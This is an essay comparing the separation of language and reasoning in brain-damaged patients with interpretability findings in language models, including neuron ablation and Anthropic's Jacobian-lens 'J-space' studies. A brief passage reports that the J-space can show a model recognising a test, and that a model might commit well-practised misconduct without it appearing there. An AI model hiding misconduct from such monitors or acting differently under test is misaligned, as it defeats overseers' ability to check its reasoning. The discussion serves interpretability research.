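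The way people receive instructions seems to affect how well they follow them. In an earlier experiment, two groups did the same task with coloured shapes, but one group had also learned rules for a second task. That group neglected more of the rules it needed, even though the researchers had said the second task wouldn't come up. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2013) found that extra rules did harm only when they belonged to the same part of a task, and that neglect set in during the first few trials, as people were turning the instructions into actions. A person can therefore fail at this step while intending to follow every instruction.

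### Good answers and bad decisions

The best-known case of a person who spoke well but behaved disastrously is EVR, a man Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) summarises his history. Surgery to remove a brain tumour when he was 35 damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. He had been prudent and responsible, but after the operation he lost his job because he was unreliable, went bankrupt in an unwise business venture, and saw his long marriage end. He later moved in with his parents. Yet he scored normally or better on almost every standard test of language, intelligence and attention. Eslinger and Damasio called his condition "acquired sociopathy".

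He also struggled with small decisions. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, which retells the case, he could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant. Antonio Damasio gives more detail in *A Modern Phineas Gage*, a chapter of *Descartes' Error*, about a patient he calls Elliot, whose history matches EVR's. When asked to sort a client's documents, Elliot might spend an afternoon deciding whether to arrange them by date, size or relevance, or stop sorting and read one of them carefully for the rest of the day. He had no trouble understanding the documents. He also did well on the Wisconsin card test, on which many of Baldo and colleagues' patients with aphasia had done poorly, completing all six sorts in 70 cards.

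In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested whether EVR had forgotten how people ought to behave, which might have explained his conduct. They gave him social and moral problems to answer in words, asking, for example, how someone might get out of an awkward situation, what an action would probably lead to, and what a person facing a moral dilemma should do. His answers were as good as those of healthy people. Damasio (1996) reports in *Somatic marker hypothesis* that patients like EVR keep their social knowledge and can use it in the laboratory.

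Answering such a question is easier than handling the situation itself. The examiner has already identified and described the problem, and a bad answer has no consequences. In daily life, EVR had to notice that a decision was due, weigh the options, stop deliberating and choose one.

Damasio's explanation is that emotion normally helps people choose by marking some options as good or bad before they have thought them through. Much of the evidence comes from a gambling task. Players choose cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run, and keeping a running total for each deck is too hard. Healthy players gradually move to the better decks, and they begin to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad one. People with ventromedial damage keep choosing from the bad decks and show no such response beforehand. Greene and Haidt (2002) describe these patients as "unable to feel their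 way through life".

Other results suggest a problem with preferences themselves. Schneider and Koenigs describe a study in which people with this damage were less consistent than others when choosing between two things. Someone might choose A over B and B over C, but then choose C over A. In another study, patients kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. People with these problems may have lost part of what it takes to hold a value, even if they can still describe their values fluently.

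Nobody has settled which explanation is right. Some studies find that people with ventromedial damage feel regret and other emotions normally, and damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes can also impair performance on the gambling task. Elliot's injury extended well beyond the ventromedial area on the right side. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of these studies, describes the causes of the patients' social difficulties as still elusive.

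Later studies also make it doubtful that moral and social judgement is entirely intact after this damage. In a 2017 study that Schneider and Koenigs describe, patients had to suggest ways out of open-ended situations, such as being unable to pay a restaurant bill or meeting an angry friend at a party. They suggested fewer workable solutions than other people, whereas EVR had done well on similar questions. In 2007, Koenigs and colleagues found that six people with ventromedial damage were unusually willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several others, though their answers to other kinds of moral dilemma were normal.

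That pattern doesn't appear in every condition that affects these areas. *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* reports that people with this dementia, which changes behaviour early on, differed from healthy people only on dilemmas that involve harming someone directly but have a fairly obvious answer. The statistical evidence for that difference was weak.

Age at injury seems to make a large difference. Greene and Haidt observe that patients like EVR mostly harm themselves, whereas two people with prefrontal damage from early childhood treated others much worse. Anderson and colleagues studied the two as adults and found that their moral reasoning was poor as well as their conduct. EVR had decades of normal life in which to learn what people expect of each other, and he could still describe those expectations after his operation. The two people injured as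 infants may never have learned them. It is hard to rule out other causes with only two cases, but these cases suggest that the areas EVR lost help people learn moral rules as well as act on them.

### Moral judgement in psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder involving shallow emotion, lack of empathy, impulsiveness and irresponsibility. People with psychopathic traits can be articulate and charming. Researchers have long asked whether they know right from wrong but don't care, or don't understand the difference.

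Most children learn early that hitting another child is wrong even if the teacher allows it, whereas talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the psychologist James Blair's finding that psychiatric patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder had trouble telling these two kinds of wrong apart.

Aharoni and colleagues later changed the test by telling offenders that exactly half of the listed acts were moral wrongs and half were breaches of convention, so an offender couldn't make a good impression by calling everything seriously wrong. Offenders with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others. *Psychopaths and blame* objects that the hint made the task easier, and that a clever person could do well by noticing how other people use moral words. Intelligence did explain 54% of the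 variation in responses. Offenders with the emotional features of psychopathy, rather than a high overall score, also tended to do worse. The objection matters to anyone who judges character by answers, including those who judge a language model by the values it states, because someone can learn which answers others accept without sharing the concern behind them.

The results also depend on the kind of harm. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathic traits had little effect on judgements about hurting people physically but impaired judgements about frightening them. Judgements about causing fear also predicted how readily people used aggression to get what they wanted. A test with questions only about physical harm might not have detected the impairment.

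Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked people whether an action in a dilemma was acceptable and whether they would do it. Psychopathic traits were linked to different answers only on the second question. This is close to EVR's pattern, although both answers were verbal responses to an imaginary situation.

Other work suggests that judgement is affected too. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research that separately measures how much people's answers to dilemmas depend on the consequences, on moral norms, and on a general reluctance to act. People with more psychopathic traits consistently give less weight to norms, while findings for consequences vary from study to study. Taken together, the research suggests that someone can give acceptable answers to many moral questions while their answers to other questions,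 or their behaviour, reveal a deficit. It doesn't support the popular image of a person who understands morality perfectly but ignores it.

### Explaining what one does not know

People can also give a fluent and sincere account of their own actions that is false. Some striking examples come from split-brain patients. Surgeons treated their severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. After the operation, what a patient sees to the left of centre reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, so the patient can act on something seen on the left without being able to say what it was.

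*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment in which a patient's left hemisphere received a picture of a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a picture of a snowy scene. He then had to point to cards that went with what he had seen. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel, which matched the snow, with his left. When the experimenter asked why, he replied that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed, rather than saying that he didn't know why he had picked the shovel.

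Patients gave similar explanations after following commands. *A little history goes a long way* describes a patient who could read with his right hemisphere. When the words "stand up" appeared on his left, he stood up and said he had needed to stretch. He may not have been lying, because the part of his brain that produced the explanation had no access to the command. He seems to have inferred a reason that fitted what he saw himself do.

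Not every patient invents a reason. *Split-Brain*, a more recent review, describes a patient called Joe. After the word "Texas" appeared on his left, he drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, and his comments showed that he had no idea why. These demonstrations also come from a small number of people who had lived with severe epilepsy, and some of their brains may have reorganised.

In *Moral judgement by the disconnected left and right cerebral hemispheres*, a split-brain patient, J.W., watched short shows and chose the nicer of two characters. When he answered with his right hemisphere, he chose the more helpful character in all eight of the simple shows. He was also right in 20 of 26 shows in which he had to consider a character's intentions, for example because an attempt to help had failed. With his left hemisphere he got 2 of 8 and 14 of 26, which is no better than guessing. So the left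 hemisphere, which usually supports speech, did worse at judging character, but this is a single patient, and he may have followed the shows less well with that hemisphere.

Healthy people also explain choices they didn't make. Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on some trials secretly swapped it for the rejected one. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* recounts that people missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down, an effect known as choice blindness. Johansson and colleagues compared the wording of these explanations with those for real choices and found no significant difference in features such as certainty, detail and emotion.

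How often people notice depends heavily on the method and on what counts as noticing:

- In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people gave ratings, and the researchers altered three ratings for each person. People detected 40.5% of the changes. The rate rose from 35% for the first change to 47% for the third.
- In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of the adolescents spoke up at the time, but 55% to 58% said afterwards that they had noticed.
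- In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers moved people's marks on a questionnaire by more than half the length of the scale. People corrected 61% of the altered answers when they discussed them, yet 72% of people let at least one stand. Many of those who made corrections assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end.

The gap between the adolescents' two rates suggests that people who don't mention a swap may still have noticed it, although a hint may have led some of the adolescents to say they had noticed. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* uses pupil measurements and behaviour to argue that many people detect a swap without reporting it. People may also accept the experimenter's version because they only weakly remember their original choice, especially when the options look alike. Choice blindness is therefore weaker evidence that people don't know their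 own preferences than it first appeared. But some people do miss the swap, and they still give a plausible reason for a choice they never made.

Such a reason can also affect what the person wants later. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people come to like a rejected option more after receiving it as their own choice. An explanation that was false when the person gave it may then become a fair description of their preferences. Psychologists can expose these errors only because they control the real cause, and doing so is just as useful for checking a language model's account of its own reasoning.

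### Do preferences and values survive aphasia?

There are now patients who lost language but kept fluid reasoning, and others who show the reverse. The evidence for a similar double dissociation between language and values or conduct is one-sided. EVR kept his language but lost his judgement, and a double dissociation would also require a patient who lost language but kept the same priorities as before.

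Direct tests of this appear to be very rare. The closest is *Decision Making Cognition in Primary Progressive Aphasia*, in which Gleichgerrcht, Torralva and colleagues (2011) gave the four-deck gambling task to ten people with a disease that gradually destroys language. The patients never learned to favour the better decks, but their results showed no relation to their scores on language tests. People with frontotemporal dementia, by contrast, sought out risk. Ten people are too few to rule out a relation to language, and a spreading disease can also damage other systems. The task also measures how people learn from wins and losses, not whether they still care about their family or their faith.

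Research on general ability can't tell us whether people with severe aphasia have trouble making decisions. Marinelli, Spaccavento and colleagues (2017), in *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia*, gave 189 of them non-verbal tests of attention, memory and reasoning. The results varied widely, so some may have trouble making decisions while others may not.

Doctors face this uncertainty whenever they need a patient with aphasia to consent to treatment. *Informed Consent in Patients with Aphasia* warns that clinicians often mistake the loss of language for the loss of judgement and leave patients out of decisions about their own care. *Person-centered care for people with aphasia* explains that the law in many places instead requires others to presume that a person can decide unless an assessment shows otherwise. This rule is a sensible way to protect patients, but it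 is not evidence that their values are unchanged.

Researchers could test the preferences of people with severe aphasia without relying much on language. They could ask them to choose between pictures of meals, outings or ways of spending money, and check whether the choices are consistent, as has already been done with ventromedial patients. They could then repeat the test months later, and compare the choices with what relatives remember from before the stroke, to see whether the person's priorities had lasted.

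### What a stated value is evidence of

Suppose a man says that honesty matters more to him than money, then keeps the extra change a cashier gives him by mistake. He may be lying about his values. He might also have meant to return the money and lost track of it, like the people who ignored the plus sign. He might know what an honest person would do but feel no pull towards doing it, as Damasio believes happened to EVR. Or he might have a mistaken picture of himself, built from the reasons he usually gives.

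His statement does show that he understands the idea of honesty and knows that other people respect it. If he can apply the idea to new examples, he understands it fairly well. For most people, such a statement is also some evidence of how they will behave, because they have usually had years to act on their values and have been criticized when they didn't. That evidence is weaker when a person has had a frontal injury, has much to gain from making a good impression, or has never faced the choice.

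*The ability to value* uses an imaginary patient to show why doctors need to assess more than a patient's reasoning. The patient is severely depressed, understands the treatment on offer, can reason about it and clearly refuses it. But the patient doesn't care whether they live or die, or even what the doctors decide to do. A standard assessment might find this patient capable of deciding, even though the refusal expresses only a preference for doing nothing.

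Conduct can also mislead. A man who once keeps money he should have returned may have had a lapse, and one who returns it while the manager is watching may only want to avoid trouble. Better evidence would come from his conduct on many occasions, including some when honesty was against his interest and he had no reason to think anyone would find out.

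## Do language models separate language from reasoning internally?

Researchers with access to a language model's internal workings can record every number the model computes, change any of them, and run the model again on the same question. This lets them switch off or replace chosen parts of the network to see which abilities fail, a method called ablation. It is a cleaner version of studying brain damage, because neurologists can't choose which part of a patient's brain a stroke destroys.

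A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer contains tens of thousands of neurons, units that each produce a number called an activation. The standard design doesn't assign some neurons to grammar and others to arithmetic, so any specialization has to develop during training.

### Looking for a language network in a model

AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, searched 18 models for units that respond selectively to language. They used a localizer from neuroscience that compares responses to sentences with responses to nonwords. Ablating these units made the models worse at language tasks, so the units were helping to process language as well as responding to it. The researchers also used other contrasts to look for units that specialise in reasoning or social understanding, with mixed results.

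A localizer measures only how active a unit is. A unit with no influence on the answer might still be more active for hard sums than for easy ones, simply because hard sums contain longer numbers. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used a method that factors in influence. The colleagues include Evelina Fedorenko, whose account of the human brain they wanted to compare with language models.

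They gave six models 46 tasks in four domains. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested reasoning about physical objects, and nine tested social reasoning. The models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters.

Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical inputs with different right answers:

- **Language:** "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is".
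- **Formal reasoning:** "132 - 129 =" should continue with 3, and "130 - 129 =" with 1.
- **Physical reasoning:** a hollow rubber duck dropped into a bath floats, and a heavy iron chain dropped into a pool sinks.
- **Social reasoning:** Ali feels joyful after winning a competition, and sad after losing one.

The researchers kept only the pairs for which a model got both answers right. They then gave each neuron a score for each pair:

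attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the original answer would change with a slight rise in the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and each extra unit of activation raises the preference for "are" over "is" by 0.4. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the two words and also affects the verb. A second neuron might respond even more strongly to the difference between "keys" and "key" but have no effect on the verb, so its gradient and score would be zero. A third might strongly promote "are" but have the same activation after both words, so it would also score zero.

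Han and colleagues summed each neuron's scores across all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1%. That left between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model's size.

### How much do different tasks share?

The researchers measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one list. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two lists of 2,000 neurons each would therefore share about 457 neurons if the tasks were in the same domain and 117 if they were in different domains.

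These numbers support a division of labour, though not a strict one. Even two tasks in the same domain share fewer than half of their top neurons. Tasks in different domains still share far more than they would by chance, since two lists of 2,000 neurons drawn at random from two million would have only about two in common.

The attribution score is an estimate that assumes a neuron's effect grows in proportion to its activation, so Han and colleagues checked it by ablation. For example, they might take the neurons that matter most for sums written in words, then give the model a sum in digits, "132 - 129 =", while setting those neurons to the activations they normally have for "130 - 129 =". If the same neurons matter for both kinds of sum, the model should move towards the wrong answer, 1.

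Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the neurons came from another task in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from a different domain. The table gives the results for each domain.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
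| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language is the domain most clearly separated from the others. Ablating language neurons barely affected reasoning, and ablating the neurons for other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. These results form a double dissociation inside the models. The social result is much weaker, and the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points could have been due to chance.

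This form of ablation is also harsher than the loss of tissue in a stroke, because it feeds the model misleading information, whereas a dead neuron provides none. The researchers tried a closer equivalent in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, by setting the activations to zero. Accuracy then fell by 6.2 points instead of 32.9 on other formal reasoning tasks, and by 8.5 instead of 19.6 on other language tasks. The effects on other domains were smaller still, so the separation remained. But the figure of 25.9 points overstates how much ability a model loses when these neurons stop working.

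Han and colleagues say the models' organisation mirrors that of the human brain. They assigned tasks to domains according to the brain network they expected each task to use, but for many of these tasks, nobody has checked that expectation by scanning people's brains. They group syllogisms with arithmetic as tasks for the multiple demand network, which is doubtful because Kean and colleagues found that harder syllogisms did not make that network more active.

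The social tasks also provide little evidence about character. Seven of the nine test whether the model can work out someone else's emotions, beliefs, goals or social role. Only two test judgements about norms, such as whether it is moral to let a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake. A model that answers "immoral" has classified a sentence correctly without having to choose an action or give anything up, so its answer provides no evidence about what it pursues. EVR's good answers to moral questions did not predict his conduct either.

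### Is the separation in the model or in the tasks?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, for example, while social tasks mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond to those words could make the tasks look related even if the model did no reasoning.

To test this possibility, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an older model with only 124 million parameters. It got both answers right for 77% of the language pairs, but for only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. Random guessing would have produced 25%. GPT-2 did worse on the reasoning pairs because it usually chose the same answer for both versions of a question. Its neurons separated language from everything else but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

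The researchers conclude that the finer divisions appear only in models that can do the tasks. But GPT-2 is a weak control, because the attribution score depends on differences between the two versions of a question, and GPT-2 largely failed to distinguish them. Its results for reasoning would probably have been disorderly whatever explains the pattern in larger models.

In a more convincing check, Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups using only the overlap between their neurons, then compared the groups with the four domains. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups scored 0.78. When they sorted the tasks by similarity of wording or meaning instead, the best of four methods scored 0.39.

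Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, gave models the same material with different instructions. For example, a model had to calculate 2 * 1 + 3, write the expression out in words, or calculate it when it was already written in words. If circuits depend mainly on what the model reads, calculating an expression and writing it out should use similar circuits. If they depend on the ability the task requires, the two calculations should use similar circuits despite their different wording.

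The second prediction was right. The study examined circuits, meaning sets of connections between parts of the model, which are a different level of organisation from the neurons that Han and colleagues studied. It also used smaller models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Kisako and colleagues then tested whether models use the same circuits for nested structure in arithmetic and in grammar. In 6 + 2 * 5, the 2 and the 5 belong together, much as "many" belongs with "students" in "many students study". Some linguists see this nesting as a deep similarity between mathematics and language, and experiments with people have found that the structure of a sum can influence how they process a sentence. The researchers asked models which part of a sum to calculate first, and which word is the main one in the innermost phrase of a sentence. The models used largely separate circuits for these tasks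 too.

Two circuits could have few connections in common and still do similar work, so the researchers also tested whether one could stand in for the other. They ran a task while disrupting every connection outside the circuit for a different task. They then measured how much of the normal behaviour survived:

faithfulness = (result with the borrowed circuit − result on the altered input) ÷ (normal result − result on the altered input)

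Suppose a model's preference for the right answer is normally 4, and −4 when the input has been altered to make that answer wrong. If the borrowed circuit produces −3, it recovers only 1 of the 8 points between them, so its score is about 0.13 and it is a poor substitute. A score of 1 would mean that it fully preserved the normal preference. Circuits for language and arithmetic were poor substitutes for each other. But the main experiments considered only the first token of each answer, so they provide little evidence about how the two abilities work together in a long explanation.

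### Where the studies disagree

The findings about grammar and arithmetic agree, but those about other kinds of reasoning do not. AlKhamissi and colleagues got mixed results outside language, whereas Han and colleagues found the same four domains in all six models.

Differences in method probably explain part of this. A localizer depends on one well-chosen contrast for each ability. Han and colleagues found the important neurons for each task separately, then checked which tasks shared them. They also excluded tasks that a model could not do reliably. If some of AlKhamissi and colleagues' 18 models were poor at reasoning, those models may have had no specialised reasoning units to find. Confirming this explanation would require running both methods on the same models and tasks.

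The domains also appear less separate when more neurons are included. When Han and colleagues kept only the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them. With the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them, a ratio of 1.4. Larger lists are bound to overlap more, which explains some of the change. The rest suggests that a few specialised neurons work alongside many that contribute a little to several kinds of task.

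Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle also found some separation between formal and functional mechanisms. They put reasoning and the recall of facts in one functional category. Han and colleagues object that this hides differences between kinds of reasoning, for which the brain uses several systems. The studies are not fully independent, because Han and colleagues took two of their eight language tasks from Hanna and colleagues' work, and Kisako and colleagues took three tasks from it.

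Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation in language models, if it exists, keeps different computations from interfering with each other. To predict the end of a detective story, a model may have to follow the grammar, the suspects' motives and the path of a bullet all at once. Separate neurons would keep those computations apart, and would also let training improve one ability without damaging another. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. One popular explanation for specialisation in the brain is that active cells use a lot of energy, so it may be efficient to use only a few of them for each task. That can't explain specialisation in language models, because training does not penalise them for using more neurons.

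### Reading a model's unspoken words

Finding the neurons that contribute to reasoning does not reveal the intermediate results they produce. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, developed a method called the Jacobian lens that can find some of these results (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

At each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. After the last layer, it converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it is likely to write next. The lens estimates which words an earlier version of the list would favour. It works in three steps:

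1. The researchers run the model on a passage and choose a layer and a token. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in the list there would affect each number in the final list, both at that token and at later ones. The resulting table of effects is a Jacobian.
2. They average these tables over many positions in 1,000 passages, which gives one table for each layer.
3. When the model reads a new prompt, they multiply its list at that layer by the average table. They then use the model's usual final step to turn the result into scores for words.

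The average table for layer ℓ is J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, where h_ℓ,t is the list at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final list at the same or a later token, t′. An activity pattern might lead to a particular word in one passage only because of something peculiar to that passage. Averaging identifies patterns that tend to make the model say the word across passages.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens listed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither word.

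Each word in the vocabulary has its own activity pattern. The J-space consists of combinations of a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

The lens might pick up words that accompany the model's reasoning without contributing to it. To check, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens found it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns, leaving everything else in the list unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

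On 50 similar two-step questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word, such as "spider", took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, such as "8", which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the first swap worked only because the "spider" pattern contains some of the pattern for "8", both swaps should take effect in the same layers.

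The results were less clear in another model, the openly available Qwen 3.6 27B. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of outside responses to the work published by Anthropic, includes one by Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind. He and two colleagues built a lens for Qwen and reproduced the central findings, but their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. In two-step factual questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate word. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, because the patterns for "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that the model hardly needs two steps to get from one to the other.

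A second swap separated fluent writing from answering questions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish and tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. The results were much the same across eight passages.

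The model therefore seems to have information about the language in at least two forms, one that it uses to write the next sentence and another that it uses to answer questions. This complicates monitoring a model through its J-space, which can also contain signs that the model has recognised a test. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might carry out a well-practised form of misconduct without using the J-space.

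### Fluency without multi-step reasoning

The researchers also removed most of what the J-space contained. At each token, they set the ten strongest patterns to zero across a range of layers. They kept the patterns for words the model was likely to output next, since removing those would have interfered with producing language as well as with reasoning.

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero. The model remained fluent, and most of its predictions on ordinary text changed much less. It could still judge whether a sentence was grammatically acceptable, identify a text's sentiment, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions.

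Sonnet 4.5 also got worse at several tasks that depend heavily on language, so language and thought did not separate cleanly. It fell below an intact Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising and writing sonnets, as well as at analogies and decoding simple ciphers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space matters when a model has to work something out about the context and use it flexibly. Writing a summary requires this, just as solving a logic puzzle does. The abilities that survived were closer to formal competence than to everything people do with language.

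On school mathematics problems, the model coped much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps partly replaced the J-space, much as Kean and colleagues suggest that words can store partial results for people.

### Do damaged models make the same errors as people?

Ablating the J-space makes a model look more like a person with damage to the multiple demand network than like S.A. The ablated model could still judge grammar, which S.A. could barely do, but it could no longer work out that the animal that spins webs has eight legs.

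An experiment by Han and colleagues provides a closer parallel to aphasia. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they switched off the neurons most important for language, the model still described the physics correctly but made errors in grammar and word forms. When they switched off the neurons for physical reasoning instead, its sentences were grammatical but its conclusions were wrong.

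The first set of errors resembles the speech of someone with mild aphasia, who may get an idea across in broken sentences. It is much less like the severe aphasia of S.A. and P.R., because the model understood a long written question and wrote a detailed reply. Although its grammar had deteriorated, the model still had to understand the problem and express the answer through language. S.A. and G.S. did not have to do this for number lists and matrix puzzles.

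The example is also a single question asked of one model. The researchers had to switch off the top 5% of neurons, instead of the top 0.1%, to make the effects visible. Ablating that many neurons for one domain in the same model lowered accuracy in the other domains by an average of 16.6 points, although that test used misleading activations instead of zeros. A proper comparison would score many of a model's errors the way clinicians score patients' speech, and test whether the model's comprehension fails along with its grammar.

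### Does reasoning through words count as reasoning in language?

Unlike the cases of S.A. and G.S., the J-space seems to be evidence against a separation between language and reasoning, since much of Claude's flexible reasoning passes through patterns that correspond to words. But the lens can find only patterns of that kind because it is built from the model's vocabulary, so it would miss an intermediate result that no single token expresses.

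In another of the commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, describe patterns that the lens would pick up poorly or not at all. A model might have a single pattern for a sheepdog, or separate ones for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to. Butlin and his colleagues also point out that patterns can be available for reasoning and report without belonging to one unified system, because different patterns might become available through different mechanisms.

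Some evidence suggests that the model uses these patterns more as concepts than as words of a particular language. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. Swapping the patterns for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese character for "long". Nanda is cautious about this result because the patterns for an English word and its Chinese translation may already be very similar.

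Other results hint that some reasoning happens outside the J-space. If the model uses the same pattern for "France" to answer different questions, replacing it with the pattern for "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Gurnee and colleagues made 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, and 76 produced the expected answer. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in patterns that don't match the number words.

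The lens also lists separate words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", not sentences, and it can't show how the model connects them. Han and colleagues' language tasks mostly test grammar and word forms, so their results are compatible with the J-space findings. A model could reason with patterns linked to single words while relying on other neurons to make verbs agree with their subjects. The evidence from patients doesn't rule out something similar in people, since S.A. kept many single words. However, the Han and J-space studies used different models, and they don't show how J-space patterns relate to the neurons for language or reasoning.

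Gurnee and colleagues suggest that word-like patterns are useful to a model because it can act only by producing text. People also move around and handle objects, so they may need more ways to represent their thoughts. If this is right, a model that can also produce images might develop visual patterns that play the same role.

### What the neuroscientists doubt

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which specialised systems do most of the brain's work without awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many systems can use it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop this theory, and they welcome the J-space as a landmark. Their reservations are especially informative because the findings appear to support their ideas.

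Dehaene and Naccache first questioned whether information enters the J-space the way it enters human awareness. In people, a faint stimulus either enters awareness or doesn't, with a sudden jump in brain activity between the two. Anthropic's team responded with a new experiment that blended two country names into one ambiguous input. Early layers reflected the mixture, while later layers settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this resembles the effect in the brain.

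They also thought 25 simultaneous patterns was a lot compared with most estimates of human working memory, which are about three or four items. Later tests suggested that many of the patterns were parts of the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at any time, and only one or two in any single layer.

Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain's workspace to depend on particular cells with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same neurons as the rest of the model's processing. They also note that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and they doubt it has a continuous sense of self.

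The most important difference for reasoning is how long a thought can last. Loops of activity in the brain can sustain and develop an idea. A language model processes each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. It can use what it computed for earlier tokens, but each new token adds only a limited number of steps. To reason for longer, the model has to write something down and continue from there.

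## Can a system learn to think from text alone?

The separation of language and thought in the brain has become the basis of a popular argument that language models cannot think. Benjamin Riley, who founded a venture called Cognitive Resonance, put it to a wide audience in November 2025 in The Verge's *Large language mistake*. According to a blogger who disagrees with him, rollofthedice2, in *The Larger Language Mistake*, a US federal court decision cited the essay within days. Riley relies on the work of Fedorenko and colleagues, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

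1. Adults can lose most of their language and still reason, and language and reasoning use largely separate brain networks.
2. Language is therefore a tool for communicating thoughts and is not itself thought.
3. A language model learns from language, by predicting the next token.
4. A language model can therefore learn to communicate but not to think.
5. More text and larger models will not change this.

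The evidence from patients with severe aphasia supports the first claim, at least for some kinds of reasoning, and the next two are fair descriptions of language and of pretraining. But these claims don't imply that a model can learn only to communicate. The cases of S.A. and G.S. show what an adult needs while solving a puzzle, not how much information language contains about reasoning or what a learner could extract from it.

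Language can be compared to chess notation. A grandmaster who could no longer read notation after a stroke might still play well, so reading notation is not the same as thinking about chess. Yet the records of a million games contain a lot of information about chess. A system that had to predict the next move in each record would do better if it kept track of where the pieces stood and which were under attack. We could find out whether it did this by testing the system, but not by studying the grandmaster.

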